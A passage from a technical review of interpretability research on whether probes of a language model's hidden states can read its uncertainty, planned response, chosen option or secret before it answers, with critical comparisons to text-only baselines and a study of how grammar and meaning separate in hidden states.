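The probes detect more than how hard a question is for students. Lugoloobi and colleagues took the majority vote of five GPT-OSS-20B answers, and the probe predicted when that vote would be wrong better than the students' scores did, at every level of reasoning. But a text-only predictor trained on the model's results can also learn where the model's weaknesses differ from students', so this result doesn't show that the probe needs the hidden states.

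On three other mathematics datasets, the AUROC for the majority vote fell from 0.78 at GPT-OSS-20B's low reasoning level to 0.64 at its high level. This fits the earlier point that the outcome of long reasoning is hard to predict. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the high level, though it may have computed more of the prediction itself.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared each pre-answer probe with the best of four text-based predictors. The most demanding predictor used the question's category (a well-known fact, an obscure fact, or an event after the model's training data ended). The category is a rough label of difficulty, so to do much better than this predictor, a probe must also distinguish between questions in the same category.

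Kazei assembled 784 questions and tested how well a probe could predict which ones Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. The probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text-based predictor. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the cutoff and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions. Resampling supported the overall advantage, but the differences within these two groups could be zero. Kazei also chose the best of 29 layers for each probe, which slightly favours the probes.

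Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result. On TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, its probe beat the text-based predictors by 21 to 25 points. On PopQA the margin was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Llama's probe also transferred between datasets, keeping about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma largely failed to transfer. Training may be the reason. Llama 3's developers taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. If so, whether a pre-answer state carries this information may depend on how developers tuned the model, and results from one model may not apply to another.

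The 25-point margin probably overstates what only Llama's internals can provide. Word frequencies can't show whether an unfamiliar name is famous, but another large language model might recognise it. The embedding-based predictors of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues were closer to such a model, and the better one matched the probe on TriviaQA.

Kazei's probes were better at telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, beating the text by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. But Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for the next token, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe may therefore have read the reply's first word rather than a judgement about what the model knows. The same caution applies to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' finding that questions on which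 models replied "I don't know" tended to score low on the correctness direction.

A probe could also detect whether the model has recalled something without detecting whether the answer is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, find that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled knowledge. When a wrong answer rests on an association the model has learned, such as when it names the city where a painter worked instead of the painter's birthplace, the hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. Wrong answers without such an association form a separate cluster that is easy to detect. A probe could therefore detect unfamiliar subjects reliably but miss most confident mistakes about familiar ones.

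### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant, along with its topic, length and everything else in the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used this control on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. Each task was a small logic puzzle in which the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

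The probe read the states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had stated a conclusion by then. In an older test, Kirin had instead cut the text at the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but an audit showed that 56% of the answers had given the correct conclusion before that line. A probe reading up to the cut could therefore succeed by checking an answer the model had already written.

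With the earlier cut, the probe predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. The difference looked large until Kirin included difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the token probabilities and six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of rules and the depth of the proof, reached 0.681. The hidden states alone reached 0.683. Both together gave 0.734, and the 95% interval for that increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109. (The six facts included which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle.)

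Across 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and puzzle facts. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

This result need not come from anything hidden in the model, however, because a classifier that read only the words of the prompt and the 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the same pairs. The probe also seems to respond to how early an answer commits. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, it chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer would commit first, and 52% otherwise. The within-question results were 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a second version of the model, and neither clearly differed from chance.

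This control can't help with the pre-answer state. If $x$ is the prompt and the model samples two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, a pre-answer probe gives them the scores

$$s(x, y_1) = s(x, y_2) = w^\top h(x) + b$$

because both answers start from the same state. Every pair is a tie, and the AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5 however much the state contains.

For the same reason, a pre-answer probe can at best estimate the chance that a sampled answer will be right. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A probe that estimated these chances perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.80 across all sampled answers, because some answers to the easier questions are wrong and some to the harder ones are right.

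Kirin also tested how much the state at the last prompt token improves on predictions from the puzzle facts alone. Adding the state raised the AUROC by 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.058. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, adding it to similar facts raised the AUROC by 0.012, again with an interval that included zero. On a set of 600 problems the gain was 0.167, but the baseline AUROC there was only 0.445, worse than guessing. In this model, then, the state before the first word predicts little beyond what difficulty already predicts, and the first tokens of reasoning predict more.

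One control that does suit the pre-answer state keeps the question fixed and changes the model that reads it. One would train two probes to predict model A's results, one on A's own pre-answer states and one on those of an equally capable model B. Model B can recognise topics, famous names and difficult proofs, but has no access to what A has learned. If A's states predict A's results better than B's states do, the extra information concerns A itself. Both probes should be the same kind of classifier, to avoid the mismatch in the work of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

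### What hidden states add to the model's own output

Other studies compare probes with information from the output, such as token probabilities and agreement among samples. This comparison tests whether the hidden states hold anything that the output doesn't already show. It doesn't test whether a probe reads the question's difficulty. A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe that only duplicates those probabilities is still reading the model's uncertainty.

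Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built an unusually full baseline. For each response they trained separate classifiers on the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement across samples. They then combined the classifiers' scores and measured how much the AUROC rose when they added the score of a hidden-state probe:

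$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*)$$

Here $S^*$ is the combined baseline and $H$ is the hidden-state score. In one task, the models had to recall the identifier of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique from its description, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, for which the table uses the baseline that includes both the chosen option and the full response.

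| Task and model | Output-side baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe scored highest on the task where it improved least on the baseline. That baseline was already near 1, which left almost no room for improvement. It also had an advantage because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could memorise which ones don't exist. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. On the more informative multiple-choice task, the hidden states did improve on the baseline. Llama's gain was 0.060 before the baseline included the full response and about a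 third smaller afterwards, so that share of the hidden states' apparent contribution had been available in the visible text.

Li and colleagues read the states at the tokens of the answer, after the model had chosen it, so their gains are not direct evidence about the pre-answer state. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reports a similar overlap. Across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal that probes detected, and readings of the output could not recover the rest.

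### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe that reads a general signal of uncertainty should keep working when the questions change. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes transferred well between sets of short factual questions, but Stacey and colleagues, who trained more than 2,000 probes, found that they often fail when the questions change more. In their leave-one-out test, they trained a probe on a mixture of datasets and tested it on a dataset left out of the mixture. The table gives results for a small neural network probe that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

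| | Trained on the same dataset | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, short-answer data | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Probe, long-answer data | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the answer, short-answer data | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer, long-answer data | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The probability of the answer needs no training, so changing the training data doesn't affect it. On short answers, it overtook the probe when they were tested on a new dataset. Across all the changes of data that Stacey and colleagues tried, only one trained method ever beat it on short answers, and only for Llama.

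Task and subject changed along with answer length, so the drop from 0.32 to 0.03 doesn't show that length made the probe fail. The short answers came from trivia, science questions and questions about a passage, while the long-answer data combined biomedical questions with summaries of news articles. The results also fell when a language model judged the answers instead of an automatic score for factual consistency, from 0.33 to 0.14 for long answers and from 0.68 to 0.55 for short ones.

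These probes averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the answer, so they had more to read than a pre-answer probe has. Stacey and colleagues also tried the last prompt token by itself, on a smaller selection of datasets and averaged over Llama and Gemma:

| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Trained on a different task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
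| Last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Both probes lost about half of their performance on a new dataset, but only the pre-answer probe lost nearly all of it when it was trained on a different task. We would expect this if the pre-answer probe relies heavily on recognising kinds of question, which helps little once the kinds change. It would also happen if the model encoded its uncertainty before every answer, but did so differently for each task.

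## Reading the answer itself before it is written

A probe can detect that a model is uncertain about a painter's birthplace without identifying Naples or Rome as likely answers. Researchers have used stories, paragraphs and explained choices to test whether the answer itself can be read, rather than just the next token, because the word that matters in these texts comes well after the first one.

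### The form and content of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the pre-answer state to predict six features of the response that followed. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in both base and tuned versions. The models always generated the most probable token, so each prompt had only one response to predict.

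| Feature to predict | What the model had to do | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the response | Follow an everyday instruction | – |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem step by step | – |
| Which of four animals appears | Add a sentence to a story that introduces an animal | 25% |
| Which of five options the model chooses | Explain in one sentence, then choose | 20% |
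| Whether the chosen option is right | Analyse a medical or science question, then choose | 50% |
| Whether the verdict is right | Discuss a factual claim, then agree or disagree | 50% |

The probes beat guessing on all four classification tasks, in both base and tuned models. Their predictions of length and number of steps followed the real values closely for the tuned models and more loosely for the base models.

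Length and number of steps are features of form, so predicting them is weak evidence that the model already has an answer. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" clearly calls for a longer reply than a question about the capital of France. Dong and colleagues did not compare the probes with a predictor that reads only the question, which might do as well. They did have the models estimate the length of their own replies in advance. The base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the real lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better. The hidden states therefore carry information about length that the models can't readily put into words.

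The animal in a story and the option chosen are part of an answer's content. In one example, a story begins with a car named Dependable, and the model's next sentence starts with "As Dependable was cruising down the highway" before introducing a parrot. The first token, "As", doesn't indicate that a parrot will appear. But some story openings make certain animals likely, such as a frog in a story set by a pond, and a predictor given only the text could learn this too.

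The model's choice of option is harder to predict from the prompt's text alone. One question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and offers a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The model explains its reasoning in a sentence and then picks B, populated areas. Predicting B from the text would require understanding the question and comparing the options, which a small probe is unlikely to learn. The probe's success is therefore fairly good evidence that the model had largely made the comparison by the end of the prompt. The questions are easy, though, and the prompt already contains the right answer.

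All the probes were small neural networks, so they could compute some of the result themselves instead of only reading it from the hidden states. Content needed the most complex probes, with performance levelling off at about 32 hidden units, compared with 16 for form and 8 for correctness. Content was also easiest to read in later layers, even though the animal or option was not the next token. This fits poorly with what Kossen and colleagues suggest, that the last layers mainly predict the next token and so carry less information about an answer that comes later.

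Probes trained on one dataset still beat guessing on another for the same task, so Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes had not just learned quirks of one dataset. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that rough labels of correctness can create a probe signal that survives transfer tests, which is a reason for caution about the correctness features. Dong and colleagues' two datasets also shared a prompt format, so their test doesn't show whether the probes would still work if the wording changed.

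Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at evenly spaced points during the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again before the animal's name. They suggest that the model first outlines the response, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the plan. But they reused their earlier probes instead of training new ones at each point, so the model may have encoded the animal differently in mid-sentence rather than lost the information.

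### The subject of the next paragraph

A probe with four or five classes can find only the answers its designer listed. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) instead tried to recover a whole paragraph of text generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from the hidden states at one token, the paragraph break before it. The model has usually written earlier paragraphs by then, so these hidden states don't precede the whole answer, but the model does use them to produce the new paragraph's first token.

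Researchers have used two methods to decode a coming paragraph from a model's hidden states. The first, which needs no training, gives a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break. It replaces the hidden states at that break, in every layer, with those saved from the original text, and the copy then generates text. Its prompt doesn't include the original text, so whatever it gets right beyond chance must come from the saved states. The second method fits a linear map from the saved states to a vector that represents the coming paragraph, and a separate system called SONAR turns the predicted vector into text.

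Pochinkov and colleagues measured how similar the text embeddings of the results were to those of the original paragraphs, with 1 as the highest possible score. They also had a language model judge how well the subject and details matched.

| What the new text is based on | Similarity | Related subject or closer | At least moderate detail in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
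| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Copied hidden states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Measured by similarity, the hidden states are about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. A different embedding model gave scores of 0.33 for the copied states, 0.51 for the linear map and 0.44 for the five tokens. The linear map recovered the subject more often than a prompt with ten real tokens, which did so in 51% of cases, but the map almost never recovered moderate detail. One possible reason is that when several paragraphs could follow, a linear map predicts something like their average, which keeps their shared subject but loses the details that differ. The copying method produces one specific paragraph instead of an average, and Pochinkov and colleagues found that it could be quite accurate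 or miss the task completely.

The blank prompt is an easy baseline to beat. In an article about Maya buildings, the state at a paragraph break may encode that topic because the earlier paragraphs were about it, regardless of what the next paragraph says. A stricter test would compare the recovered text with other paragraphs from the same article.

Another experiment partly deals with this by changing the subject between paragraphs, for example from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture. Pochinkov and colleagues applied the copying method to Gemma 2 9B at tokens around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, similarity to the second subject was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. The state at the break can therefore lead the model to write about the new subject, not just the old one. The new subject may already have been present before the break despite the low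 figure, because the method shows only what the model would write next, and at that point the model still had to finish a sentence about the first subject.

Pochinkov and colleagues swapped layers between two runs to find which ones carry the subject. The prompt asked for 50 words about cleaning a house, followed by 50 words about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved each version's hidden states at the break between the two passages, then built hybrids with the layers up to some point from one version and the rest from the other. They put each hybrid into a blank prompt and measured which subject the continuations resembled. In a model with 42 layers, swapping layers 0 to 25 changed the similarity by less than 0.05, while swapping layers 25 to 35 changed it by 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer added about 0.1, which they attribute to its direct effect on the first token.

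Because the hybrid overwrites every layer, a state below the last layer can affect the output only when later tokens attend to it. The result therefore suggests that those middle-to-late layers hold information about the subject that later tokens can use, beyond the choice of the first word. The experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the break, because the blank prompt has no other source of information about the subject, while in ordinary writing the model could attend to the words "monster trucks" in the request.

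They also tried once from a true pre-answer state, at the line break after the prompt. A linear map from that state to an outline of the whole text matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but matched even minimal detail in only 24%. The subject matches are unsurprising, since the prompts specified a title and the topics to cover.

### Choosing an option before finding its letter

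Multiple-choice questions offer a simple case of meaning apart from wording, because a researcher can change the letter assigned to each option without changing the option's content. If a model selects the right option first and finds its letter afterwards, its hidden states should at some point identify the option but not the letter.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested whether the correct answer can be read from a model's hidden states before it writes one. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B 2,365 school science questions, each with four options. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be the letter of an option. They trained linear probes to identify the correct option from the hidden state at the line break after the last option, and from the states at the tokens of "Answer: (". At the line break, the probes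 began to identify the correct option in the middle layers. At the answer tokens, they did so only in late layers, where accuracy often came close to 100%, compared with 25% for guessing.

In these prompts the second option is always B, so the probe could have learned either the position or the letter. Wong and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters and keeping the options in order, without retraining the probes. For example, the first option might now be C. They then scored the same probes against both targets:

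| Target after the shuffle | At the line break after the options | Just before the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the correct option | Accurate in middle layers | Fails |
| Letter of the correct option | Fails in every layer | Near perfect in late layers |

So the models represented which option was correct before they represented its letter. The strict pre-answer state here is the state at the opening bracket, and its late layers mainly hold the next token. A study that probed only those layers would miss the stage at which the model still represents the correct option separately from its letter.

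However, the probe reads an answer's position in a list, which is not quite its meaning. It has the same four classes for every question, so it can learn "first option" but not "white" or "grey". The prompt also lists the possible answers, so the model has to select one instead of recalling it, as it would if asked to name the capital of France without any options.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the models use what the probes read. They took pairs of prompts with different correct letters and copied the relevant part of the state from one run into the other. If $\ell$ is the score (before the softmax) of the first prompt's correct letter, their measure is

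$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

which is 0 if the copying has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the first prompt's answer. Copying what the four-way probe reads had almost no effect at the line break after the options. At the opening bracket, the measure rose above 1.

Another experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that the model uses the early selection by a different route, although the previous result alone could mean that it doesn't use it at all. They used a second kind of probe to read, at the line break after each option, whether that option is correct. When they copied this reading, a single number, between options with the same letter, faithfulness for Llama reached 0.87 if the two prompts differed in their letters and 0.75 if they differed in the order of their contents. For Qwen it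 was 0.45 and 0.38. Copying the number between options with the same content had no useful effect (−0.28 to 0.05).

They take this as a sign that the number is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that an option with the same content is correct in both prompts, so copying its number hardly changes anything. Copying between options with the same letter makes a wrong option look right, so the model tends to choose it. If so, the models mark each option as right or wrong while reading the list, and use these marks when they produce the letter. The summary after the last option may be readable even if the models don't use it to produce the letter.

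### Answers that settle during writing

For yes-or-no questions, a researcher can track the model's answer without training a probe. Zhang and colleagues use a score $\delta$, the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They define the lead as the number of tokens between when the model commits to an answer and when it writes that answer.

They measured it in Qwen3-4B under four conditions. In the basic condition, the model had to use a fixed five-line template to say whether the sum of four numbers was even.

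| Condition | Accuracy | Average verdict token | Average lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic (verdict "yes" or "no") | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| Reworded prompt and line labels | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 |
| Verdict "affirmative" or "negative" | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Different task: is a + b greater than c + d? | 84% | 36.6 | 31.1 |

Changing the answer words left the lead almost the same, so the result doesn't depend on the particular words "yes" and "no". But all of these states come after the model has started writing, and the text often reveals the answer before the verdict. In the basic template, the third line contains the total and the fourth the word "even" or "odd". The median lead was 10 tokens, and by a rough count the model finishes writing the total 10 tokens before the verdict. So in a typical run, the model may commit to an answer only after the text it has written makes the answer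 obvious.

In the comparison task, the model committed to an answer at about token 5 on average, before it had written out either sum. It may have settled earlier here because a rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums is larger, while deciding whether a total is even requires exact digits. The early answers were also less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read $\delta$ from the hidden state. This is close to the transfer test that is missing for uncertainty, except that the probe predicts the answer and the states are taken later. Layer 21 probes trained and tested on the same condition reached correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. One probe trained on the basic, reworded and changed-verdict conditions together did about as well on each (0.94 to 0.96). But when the training data left out the tested condition, the correlation fell to 0.73 for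 the changed answer words and 0.44 for the reworded prompt. Probes that combined several layers fell to 0.70 and 0.38, respectively.

The information was therefore present in every condition, but no single direction found in some conditions transferred fully to the others. Rewording the prompt weakened this transfer more than changing the answer words did. The difference is less surprising given that changing the answer words affects only the last line of the template and leaves the text before the verdict nearly the same. The drop to 0.44 matters more for the claim that meaning is stored apart from wording, because the task and the possible answers stayed the same and only the phrasing around them changed.

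Zhang and colleagues pushed the state at layer 24 along the direction the probe had found, but this had little effect. At the strongest setting, $\delta$ moved in the intended direction in 68% of states, and the average shift across all states was 0.115. Changing the favoured answer would have required an average shift of 2.58, more than twenty times as large. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of states, and no final answer changed in the small number of full responses they generated. They also steered individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions. Steering the heads from which $\delta$ was easiest to read worked no better than steering randomly chosen ones (average shifts of 0.026 and 0.070, respectively). A probe can therefore read the answer very accurately along a direction even when pushing the state along it barely affects the answer.

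Longer reasoning seems to delay a model's commitment to an answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks which action a model favours as it reasons about what to do next. The favoured action changed six times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. In the shortest quarter of reasoning texts, the median point of commitment was 32% of the way through, and in the longest quarter it was 60%. The prompt alone made these models lean towards some actions before the first word, but they had not yet settled on one. This fits the poor calibration of base models that reason step by step.

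### One answer or a distribution

When the prompt leaves the answer open, a probe can't read a choice that the model hasn't made. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* describes a simple test for this in a game of twenty questions. The player gives up and asks for the secret object, and the agent names one that fits all its earlier replies. The player then has the agent regenerate that last reply. If it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, it had not fixed on one at the start. The paper adds that a developer could easily make the agent commit to an object by letting it record one in a monologue hidden from the player.

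In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a systematic experiment. A model hosted a game of Hangman with a secret word, or played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the game so far, and one was the answer the model had given when asked for the secret. The model passed only if it confirmed that answer and rejected the other four. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and method.

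| Share of games passed | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hangman, visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, hidden reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Illness, visible conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Illness, hidden reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |

In the first and third rows, the researchers deleted the model's reasoning after each turn, as many chat systems do. In the other two rows, the reasoning stayed in the model's context, so a secret written there could guide later replies. The jump in Hangman shows that the models could stick to a word once they had written it down.

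Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the visible conversation can keep a secret that the conversation leaves open and answer consistently with it. Suppose two words still fit the game and the next guess requires a different reply for each. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same for both words, so it can't be right for both. Strictly, this rules out only a secret that varies between games with identical conversations. A model that used "jazz" in every game could still answer consistently, because the prompt would determine the secret and the hidden state could contain it. The low scores suggest that the models didn't keep a fixed secret either, at least not in a form that guided their later replies.

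Asking a model about an earlier choice adds tokens and so produces a new hidden state. The replies reflect what the model favours after the question, which may differ from anything it represented before. Shkolnikov raises this objection to an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who asked a model for its secret at different turns of a guessing game and interpreted the changing replies as a changing belief.

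A model could in principle host a number-guessing game perfectly without having picked a number. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) analyses a game in which the host picks a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right. An ideal host with no number could score each guess against a new number drawn at random from those still possible. In simulations, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either host. We can't tell the two hosts apart from the record of a game, just as we can't tell from samples whether a model picks a city and then a wording or stores four strings.

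ChatGPT Voice fell well short of this ideal in five number-guessing games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played against it in November 2026. It said each time that it had chosen a number, but it contradicted itself in every game, with the first contradiction coming between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six scores left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the players guessed 73685, it scored the guess as two digits right. It named a number at the end of four games, and each number conflicted with at least four of its own scores. "A set of possible objects" is therefore too generous a description of what this system maintained, because its replies stopped fitting any number.

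In these games the model invents something, whereas its answer to a question about the capital of France is determined by the prompt and its training. Questions about the birthplaces of obscure painters fall in between, because several answers are possible and some are more probable than others. When several answers are possible, the probes described above don't show whether the pre-answer state holds the whole distribution or only the most probable answer. Suppose a model would introduce a frog in 60% of samples and an owl in 40%. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their label might be "frog" every time, and a probe could learn to predict that label perfectly without detecting anything about the owl. They suggest training probes on the distribution of sampled responses instead, but leave this to future work.

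*Beyond Tokens* addresses part of this question. Its predictor learns to estimate the share of samples that have the same meaning as a given draft, but it reads hidden states averaged over the draft's tokens. The candidate answer is therefore already in the text, and the predictor doesn't have to recover the possible meanings from the prompt.

A direct test would train a linear probe on the hidden state before the answer starts to predict the probability of each answer meaning, using many sampled answers per question. It would score the probe by the same remaining error that Nakkiran and colleagues measured for their adapters. The most informative questions would have the same top answer but different second answers. For example, the model might answer Naples 60% of the time for each of two painters, with Rome as the alternative for one and Berlin for the other. A probe that detects only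 the top answer would give the same result for both painters.

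## How far grammar and meaning are separated in hidden states

If a probe finds the coming answer in a hidden state, the state contains that information but may still mix the answer with its wording. Most tests of how far models separate meaning from wording use sentences that the model reads. Researchers can change the meaning of these sentences while keeping the grammar fixed, or the reverse, which is harder with text the model has yet to write. Grammar is only part of wording, which also includes word choice.

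### What separation could look like

A model could handle grammar in its early layers and meaning in later ones. Within one layer, it could use some neurons for grammar and others for meaning, where a neuron is a single number in the hidden state. It could also spread both properties over all its neurons but give each property its own direction. For example, if a hidden state consists of the two numbers $g+m$ and $g-m$, where $g$ stands for the grammar and $m$ for the meaning, both numbers change with both properties, so neither neuron is specialised. But their sum depends only on the grammar, and their difference only on the meaning.

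Even when a probe can read both properties, the model may store every combination of them separately. Take the model that stores four strings, and suppose its hidden state has one number for each:

| Answer | Hidden state |
| --- | --- |
| "Paris" | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| "It's Paris" | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| "Lyon" | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| "It's Lyon" | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear probe can read the city by adding the first two numbers in the hidden state, and the wording by adding the first and third. But the step from Lyon to Paris is (1, 0, −1, 0) in the short answers and (0, 1, 0, −1) in the answers with "It's". These directions are at right angles, so a probe fitted on the short answers gives both "It's Paris" and "It's Lyon" a score of zero.

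A transfer test on a new wording would expose this problem, but erasing one property and checking the other would not. If we remove the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), which distinguishes the cities, a probe can still read the wording perfectly.

### Averaging sentences to isolate grammar and meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, isolated the two properties by averaging hidden states over sentences that share one of them. They used about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, which chatbots had written to fit 96 grammatical patterns. A pattern is a sequence of word classes, such as pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, article, plural noun. One set of sentences looks like this:

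| Role | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Original | "We must carefully observe the rules" |
| Same grammar, different meaning | "We can barely see the stars" |
| Same meaning, different grammar | "The rules must be followed with care" |
| Translation | "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" |

The grammar vector $S$ for a sentence is the average hidden state of other sentences with the same pattern. Their meanings vary, so averaging should cancel most of the meaning and keep the grammar. The meaning vector $T$ is the average hidden state of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. To remove the grammar from a sentence's state, Acevedo and colleagues subtract the part that lies along $S$, using the same formula that erases a probe's direction. To remove the meaning, they subtract the part that lies along $T$. They don't subtract the whole vector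 because that would add the same new component to a sentence and its paraphrase, making them look more alike than they are.

For each whole sentence, they either joined the hidden states of the last few tokens into one long vector or averaged them. They then compared neighbourhoods. If sentence 12 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 5, the paraphrase of sentence 12 should also be close to the paraphrase of sentence 5. They ranked all $N$ paraphrases by closeness, recorded the rank of the expected one, and did the same in the opposite direction. With average ranks $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$, the similarity is

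$$1 - \frac{\bar r_1 + \bar r_2}{N}$$

With 2,000 sentences and an average rank of 100 in both directions, the similarity is 0.9. Unrelated sentences have an average rank of about 1,000 and a similarity of zero, as Acevedo and colleagues found when they paired sentences at random.

### What removal did in DeepSeek-V3

In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), sentences with the same grammar had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the tokens. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and clearly lower again only at the last layer. The layers therefore only partly separate grammar from meaning, since grammar is still visible where meaning is strongest. *TokDrift* (2025) reports a similar pattern for program code. When a rewrite changed the tokens but not what the code did, the hidden states before and after the rewrite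 were most alike in the middle layers.

Removing a sentence's meaning vector greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers, while removing another sentence's reduced it less. The meaning vectors were made without English, so this is better evidence than the erasure in the four-string example. Something that six other languages have in common also accounts for much of the similarity between two English wordings.

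Removing the grammar vector had a larger side effect than removing the meaning vector. Removing the meaning vector left sentences with the same grammar about as similar as before, as did removing an unrelated meaning vector. Removing the grammar vector made paraphrases noticeably less similar, though not by as much as removing the meaning vector did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing grammar also removes information that matters for meaning, such as where each noun stands relative to the verb.

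The grammar vectors may also contain some meaning. Every sentence with the example's pattern has a modal verb such as "must" or "can", so their average may keep a sense of obligation or ability. The paraphrase also contains "must", so removing the grammar vector could remove some of the meaning it shares with the example.

A second test of these side effects gave different results. The researchers used a linear probe to identify which of the 96 patterns a sentence followed. Separately, they checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences most similar to it. The table gives the best layer's result for each measure.

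| What they removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's meaning vector | 85% | 66% |
| The sentence's grammar vector | 10% | 90% |
| An unrelated meaning vector | 85% | 83% |
| An unrelated grammar vector | 81% | 85% |

Here, removing the grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find, as one would expect if grammar makes it harder to match sentences with the same meaning but different structures. The neighbourhood measure also depends on how the other sentences are arranged, and removing a different grammar vector for each pattern may disturb that arrangement. So it isn't clear that removing grammar damages the meaning itself.

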